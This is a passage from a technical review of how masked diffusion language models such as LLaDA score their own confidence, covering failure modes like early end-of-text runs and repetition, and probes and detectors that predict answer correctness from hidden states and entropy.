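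The model's confidence in these tokens may be accurate at first. Most answers are presumably shorter than 256 tokens, so the last position probably should hold an end-of-text token. But once the program has written that token, the position before it becomes a likely end too, and the run can grow backward until no room is left for the working. Neither a calibrated score nor one that checks each token against real text would prevent this, because each end-of-text token looks right. RemeDi's reinforcement stage might prevent it, since it rewards correct answers and trains the order in which the program fills positions.

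### Confidence next to fixed text

Park and colleagues prevented most of the early endings by placing the phrase "The answer is" near the end of the answer before generation started. The share of end-of-text tokens fell from 66% to 5%. Accuracy rose to 56.2% in their main results and 49.9% in a later comparison of different phrases.

The phrase caused a new problem. Confidence at the blanks around it quickly became very high, and the program filled many of them in the first 15% of the steps, when there was hardly any working to support them. The phrase makes the form of the nearby text predictable, since a number and a full stop usually follow, but it contains no information about which number is right. The network's confidence in the form may be carrying over to a particular number.

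Their correction lowers the confidence c of each blank according to its distance d from the phrase and the share p of the answer that the program has filled so far:

$$c'=c\,\bigl[1-w\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr],\qquad w=\min\bigl(1,\ \beta e^{-d/\kappa}\bigr)$$

The settings for GSM8K are κ = 14, β = 1.3 and γ = 0.85. At the start, the correction multiplies the confidence of a blank next to the phrase by almost zero and of a blank 14 positions away by about 0.52. When half the answer is complete, these factors are about 0.45 and 0.73, and by the end the correction has disappeared. It changes only the order in which the program fills the blanks, not the probabilities of the words.

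| Method | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any order, no phrase | 14.9% |
| Phrase only | 49.9% or 56.2% |
| Phrase and a constant reduction near it | 72.3% |
| Phrase and a reduction that fades | 76.9% |
| Ordinary blocks of 32 | 72.3% |

When a single full stop replaced the phrase, accuracy was 54.1% without the correction and 74.7% with it, so the meaning of the fixed text matters little. The correction also raised LLaDA's scores from 22.4% to 29.0% on MATH-500 and from 28.7% to 32.9% on HumanEval.

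These gains show that the program had been filling the blanks near the phrase too early, but not how much of the extra confidence came from the phrase. The correction also delays the end of the answer, which He and colleagues found helps even without an inserted phrase. Applying the same reduction without the phrase would separate the two effects.

PRISM and RemeDi could both learn to give low scores to a number written after "The answer is" while the working is still blank. A perfectly trained PRISM score would be low there because many numbers could fit, and RemeDi's label for the blank would be low whenever the network gave a wrong number high probability. But a perfectly trained network's ordinary token probability would also be low there, so the overconfidence comes from imperfect training. Random masking rarely produces a text that is blank except for one phrase near the end, so a learned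 score trained on the same kind of masked text could easily have the same weakness.

### Common words first

A program that ranks positions by confidence also favors words that are easy to guess. The clearest case is the baseline in *DiLaDiff* (Lemercier, Geffner and colleagues, 2026), a small masked model about the size of the smallest GPT-2. The model wrote varied text when the program filled positions in random order, but when the program filled them in order of the model's confidence, the model repeated tokens such as "the" and the full stop until the text was unusable.

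High confidence can lead to wrong answers even when the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a text of 1,024 tokens is blank, the model gives "the" a probability of 5% at every position, and no other word gets more than 1%. If the program draws a word for each position, about 51 positions will get "the". Those words have the highest confidence, so a program that keeps the top 20 will keep 20 copies of "the". The only words in the model's next input are then those copies, and it predicts more of them.

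Lemercier and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for larger models, where confidence works well as a guide. Their model first generates a compressed representation of the whole text, then uses it to choose the words. Confidence ordering worked much better with this model, although the text became less varied.

A milder form of the bias appears in models that can solve math problems. *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models* (2025) found that these models fill in spaces and punctuation early, and tested whether this matters by sometimes rejecting those choices in favor of a more meaningful token. Accuracy on GSM8K rose as rejections became more frequent. The suggested reason is that an early line break or full stop fixes the shape of a sentence before the model has determined what it needs to contain.

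PRISM's ordinary score would have the same bias, because its target is also the probability of a word in its context, which is usually higher for "the" than for a rare noun. Fomenko and colleagues got repetitive text when they always remasked the tokens with the lowest PRISM scores. This is some evidence for the bias, although they used the score to rewrite tokens, not to choose the first ones. The entropy correction that Kim and colleagues tested should reduce the bias, since it compares a word with the alternatives at its own position. RemeDi's labels at masked positions are higher where one word is easy to guess, so its supervised stage would favor those positions too.

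### Early errors that become context

A wrong token can look better the longer it stays in the text. A diffusion model, unlike an autoregressive one, can score the token again after filling in words on both sides, and it may have picked words that fit the mistake. In *Revise, Don't Freeze*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that confidence in a wrong token may rise for this reason. Yao describes the same cycle in models that overwrite tokens directly, where a wrong replacement affects both its neighbors and later checks of its own position.

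In the multiplication example, writing the second 74 would raise an ideal model's probability for the first from 0.001 to 1.0.

Yu and colleagues had LLaDA fill in masked text and kept its most confident predictions. They then left the wrong ones visible and had the network predict those positions again. Its top choice was the same wrong token 70.1% of the time and the original token 9.2%. Some of the "wrong" tokens were probably acceptable alternatives to the original. The network may also copy visible tokens because training doesn't cover its output at those positions. *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (2025) gives this lack of training as a reason to add a separate network that predicts errors.

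The test shows that LLaDA tends to keep its mistakes, but not that its confidence in them grows. One could measure that by masking a known error at every step and recording the probability the model assigns to it as the surrounding text fills in. Yu and colleagues cite a different experiment, in which a retrained model scored 68.0% when it wrote the answer before the reasoning and 66.0% when it wrote the reasoning first. This suggests that the retrained model can recover from an early answer, but the experiment didn't track the probability of any wrong token.

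The retraining took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The model filled in part of a text, the program kept the most confident 30% of those predictions, and the model then learned to recover the original words. Afterward it kept only 17.0% of its wrong tokens and restored the original word for 50.2% of them. The second figure is surprisingly high for words the model had just got wrong, perhaps because the test, like the training, drew words with some randomness, so the original word had often been the model's first choice.

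The new training helped most when the program could overwrite any token at every step. The original LLaDA solved 48.0% of GSM8K problems this way, down from 55.3% under normal generation, while the retrained model solved 68.3%. With ReMDM, which masks a token before replacing it, the retrained model did slightly worse than the original. A score trained to expose errors in one setting may therefore not help a program that uses it differently.

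With a learned score, the timing of remasking would be crucial. A perfect PRISM score would reveal the first 74 as a mistake only until the program wrote the second, so the program would have to remask the first before then. On web text, Kim and colleagues allowed remasking only in the second half of the steps, when the later text may already agree with the mistake. RemeDi can remask a token at any step, but it would probably give a number as plausible as 74 a high score from the start.

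## Scores trained on whether the answer was right

In supervised training, RemeDi and PRISM train their scores to predict whether a token belongs in a text. A score can also be trained on finished answers graded right or wrong, and it can use much more than the output probabilities. At each position, every layer of the network produces a hidden state, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaDA-8B). If a simple classifier on these numbers separates right answers from wrong ones better than token probability does, the network contains information about correctness that token probability doesn't capture.

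### The Latent Correctness Readout

Yadav and colleagues built such a classifier in their August study. Their Latent Correctness Readout takes the hidden states h_i from one layer, averages them over the n tokens of the answer, and applies logistic regression:

$$r=\sigma\Big(u\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i+b\Big)$$

They fitted the weights u and the constant b on LLaDA's graded answers to 200 GSM8K prompts with swapped letters, and chose the layer by cross-validation on the same prompts. The fitting does not change LLaDA, and scoring an answer requires no further generation.

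On 400 other noisy prompts, the readout had an AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.575 for token probability. Overall, 37.2% of the answers were right. Keeping only the higher-scoring half raised this to 50.5% with the readout and 42.5% with token probability. Yadav and colleagues also tried ten signals that take less compute, including average token entropy, the least confident token and answer length, but none reached an AUROC of 0.590.

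### Asking the model again

Another way to measure confidence is to have the model answer the same question several more times and count how often the new answers agree with the original.

| Score for the original answer | Extra answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0 | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| Readout | 0 | 0.665 | 0.123 |
| Agreement | 1 | 0.711 | 0.394 |
| Agreement and readout | 1 | 0.754 | 0.181 |
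| Agreement | 10 | 0.842 | 0.117 |

With one extra answer, agreement is either yes or no, so AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the agreement rates for right and wrong answers. An AUROC of 0.711 therefore means that LLaDA repeated right answers about 42 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With three or more extra answers, each requiring a full generation, agreement alone does better than agreement combined with the readout. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this, and present the readout as evidence about what the network contains rather than as the best tool when there is computation to spare.

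Agreement can also expose errors that support each other, because each new generation starts from a blank answer. In the multiplication example, a new generation would almost always produce 84 instead of the two matching 74s. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, the answers will agree and the mistake will go undetected.

### Half the gain was there before the answer

The readout might be detecting hard questions rather than wrong answers. To test this, Yadav and colleagues ran LLaDA on the prompt alone and trained a classifier on those hidden states. Its AUROC was 0.647, compared with 0.720 for the matching classifier on the answer's hidden states. The second figure is higher than 0.665 because both classifiers in this test were also trained on clean prompts. A classifier could therefore achieve about half of the improvement over token probability before LLaDA had written anything.

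This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own argument that a score based on the prompt can't help to decide which answers to trust, because it is the same for every answer to a question. The test has only one answer per question, so a score that only measures the question's difficulty can still rank answers well. The argument would hold if the test compared several answers to the same question.

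The readout also depends on the task. Yadav and colleagues refitted it for each of eleven benchmarks, and it helped on only five: GSM8K, SVAMP (simpler math problems), TriviaQA and two sets of science questions. On WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, the readout lowered the AUROC by 0.070, although cross-validation on the training prompts had predicted a gain of 0.081. A classifier with thousands of weights and a few hundred training examples can easily learn patterns that don't carry over. The GSM8K readout gave a gain of only 0.021 on ARC-Challenge without refitting, compared with 0.105 after refitting.

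The size of the gain is uncertain even on GSM8K. It averaged 0.073 over four random draws of the noise, but one draw gave a loss of 0.037.

The hidden information also exists in LLaMA-3, an autoregressive model. The same method raised its AUROC on noisy prompts from 0.628 to 0.721, almost the same gain as LLaDA's. On clean prompts, LLaMA-3's AUROC rose by 0.016, which could be chance.

### Probes on code models

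In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of information in six diffusion models that write code. Their probe subtracts the average hidden state of failing programs from that of passing programs, then scores each program by how far its hidden state lies along the resulting direction. They compared only attempts at the same problem. At each model's best layer, the probe had an AUROC between about 0.68 and 0.82.

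The probe could have learned to recognize sloppy code instead of incorrect code. To check, Miglani and colleagues made small changes to programs, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and tested whether the probe could distinguish altered programs that still passed from ones that failed. With DiffuCoder-7B, the AUROC was 0.670 on one benchmark and 0.692 on another, so the probe responds to small errors.

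They then compared the probe with measures of the model's own confidence. On a separate set of DiffuCoder programs, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842, against 0.838 for average token entropy. The entropy was computed from the model's outputs at visible positions, which are untrained, but it still did better than the probability of the program's tokens with the whole program masked (0.798). For Qwen2.5-Coder, an autoregressive model, the probe did slightly worse than token probability (0.677 against 0.703).

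The DiffuCoder comparison covers 19 problems with five attempts each, so each problem has four or six pairs of one passing and one failing program. Reversing the ranking of one pair changes the average AUROC by about 0.01, more than twice the probe's lead. Miglani and colleagues also chose the probe's best layer using the same programs they tested it on, which favors the probe. The result gives no reason to prefer the probe over entropy, but 19 problems are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

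### Steering toward correct code

If a direction in the hidden states separates passing programs from failing ones, adding it during generation might produce better programs. Miglani and colleagues tried this with DiffuCoder on 30 tasks:

| Change to the hidden states | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Toward passing programs | 14 |
| Toward failing programs | 5 |
| Along a random direction, or its opposite | 15 or 14 |

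Pushing toward failure does much more damage than a random push of the same size, so the direction does affect what the model writes. Pushing the other way doesn't help. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a pass/fail verdict is too coarse to repair code, because the probe averages over failures that need different fixes, such as a changed comparison operator or an added line. Yadav and colleagues also saw no change in accuracy when they added the readout's direction while LLaDA answered 100 noisy math prompts.

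### Why both studies can be right

Hidden states predict correctness clearly better than the model's own confidence in Yadav and colleagues' study, but only about as well in Miglani and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Yadav and colleagues' main result comes from garbled prompts, where token probability ranks answers poorly and average entropy does little better (0.584). Miglani and colleagues used ordinary programming tasks, where entropy left much less room for improvement. LLaMA-3's tiny gain on clean prompts also supports this explanation.

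Entropy may also work better on code than on math. A math answer can go wrong because of one misread number and still read fluently after that. The failed programs that Open-dCoder wrote in the planted-error study typically differed from the reference in dozens of tokens, so entropy may be high in many places in a failing program.

The studies also differ in whether they compare answers to different questions or answers to the same question. Suppose a model gets easy questions right 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and a test contains equal numbers of both. A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones has an AUROC of 0.9 across questions, but 0.5 between two answers to the same question. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 across programming tasks for a probe that reads only the end of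 the prompt, and so would give every attempt at a task the same score.

Miglani and colleagues' comparison eliminates difficulty as a factor, which presumably removes much of the readout's advantage, though perhaps not all of it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, found that surface features of the text predict correctness across questions about as well as hidden states do, but that a signal remains when comparing two answers to the same question. Sampling several LLaDA answers to each GSM8K question, with clean and noisy prompts, and ranking them against each other would show how much of the readout's advantage remains.

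### Detectors that follow the whole generation

Other researchers have built detectors that use every generation step to identify false answers. They tested these detectors mostly on short factual and commonsense questions with normal prompts. The results suggest that the model's ordinary uncertainty contains more information than a simple average shows.

*DynHD* (Qian, Tan and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the padding after short answers, which can hide one doubtful name when entropies are averaged. Its detector records the mean, the highest and the top few entropies at each step. A trained network then compares how these values change across steps with the pattern expected for a correct answer.

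Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, use no training at all. They add up the entropy of each token at the step when the program unmasks it, with more weight on later steps:

$$\mathrm{TRE}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{t}{T}\sum_{i\in U_t}H_t(i)$$

U_t is the set of positions unmasked at step t of T, and H_t(i) is the entropy of the prediction at position i. The weights matter little. On TriviaQA, equal weights lowered the AUROC only from 0.822 to 0.811, whereas averaging late-step entropy over all positions gave 0.640. Because TRE is a sum, it also grows with the length of the answer, so it may partly measure length.

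Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeMTS*, train a larger network on the entropies of all tokens at all steps, together with hidden states. These are the average AUROCs on the same three question sets:

| Detector | Trained on graded answers | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceDet (an earlier detector) | Yes | 0.720 | 0.808 |
| TRE | No | 0.827 | 0.811 |
| DynHD | Yes | 0.842 | 0.843 |
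| DeMTS | Yes | 0.873 | 0.874 |

Training improves on the untrained sum by up to 0.063. When DeMTS scored answers from a question set it hadn't been trained on, its average fell to 0.735, below TRE's. The untrained sum may therefore be safer for new kinds of questions.

As a control, Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026), *HIVE*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge answers from the text of the question and answer alone, without access to the diffusion model. Its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 in six tests. Adding selected hidden states from the last steps of generation raised the AUROC by only 0.017 to 0.046, so most of the performance came from a second model reading the text. The same Qwen model also supplied most of the grades, so the checker may share the grader's mistakes. A text-only checker would be a useful comparison for the Latent Correctness Readout too.

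### From a wrong answer to the wrong token

A detector that learns from whole answers can tell a user to distrust an answer, but not which word to distrust. The readout's formula shows why. Before the sigmoid, its score is an average of one number per token:

$$u\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i+b=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\,(u\cdot h_i+b)$$

One could display these numbers as token scores, but training constrains only their average. For example, only "Five" is wrong in the seven-word sentence "Five apples were used for the pies". A value of −7 at "Five" and 0 elsewhere averages −1, as does −1 at every word, so the label "wrong" fits both equally well. The hidden state at "pies" also contains information about "Five", because the network combines information from all positions.

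The Sudoku probe that predicted wrong cells avoided this problem because every cell had its own label. In prose, someone would have to mark the wrong words. *TDGNet* (Hemmat, Torr and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that tracks how strongly tokens attend to one another during generation, and says it can evaluate single tokens as well as whole answers. The detector's average AUROC for whole answers is 0.68 on LLaDA and 0.73 on Dream.

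Sampling can locate errors without labels. In *OSCAR*, Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) have the model write eight answers, each with a random unmasking order, and measure how much the final tokens differ at each position. They then flag the 20% of positions with the most disagreement. They report that these flags catch a far larger share of the wrong tokens than random flags, which would catch 20%, and a larger share than the strongest trained alternative.

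However, comparing answers position by position can mark correct tokens as wrong when the wording differs. "Six apples went into the pies" and "The pies took six apples" have the same meaning but differ at almost every position. A program that flags a fixed 20% of positions will also flag many correct tokens when an answer has only one wrong word.

For longer reasoning, a separate model can judge each step. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) distinguishes verifiers that check only the final result from process reward models, which locate errors within a response. *Test-Time Scaling with Diffusion Language Models via Reward-Guided Stitching* (2026) applies an existing process reward model to math solutions from a diffusion model. It splits each solution into sentences and scores each sentence from 0 to 1, based on the question and the text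 up to that point. A later 74 therefore can't make an earlier 74 look right, as it can with PRISM. But the score covers a whole sentence, so remasking only the wrong number would still require finding it.
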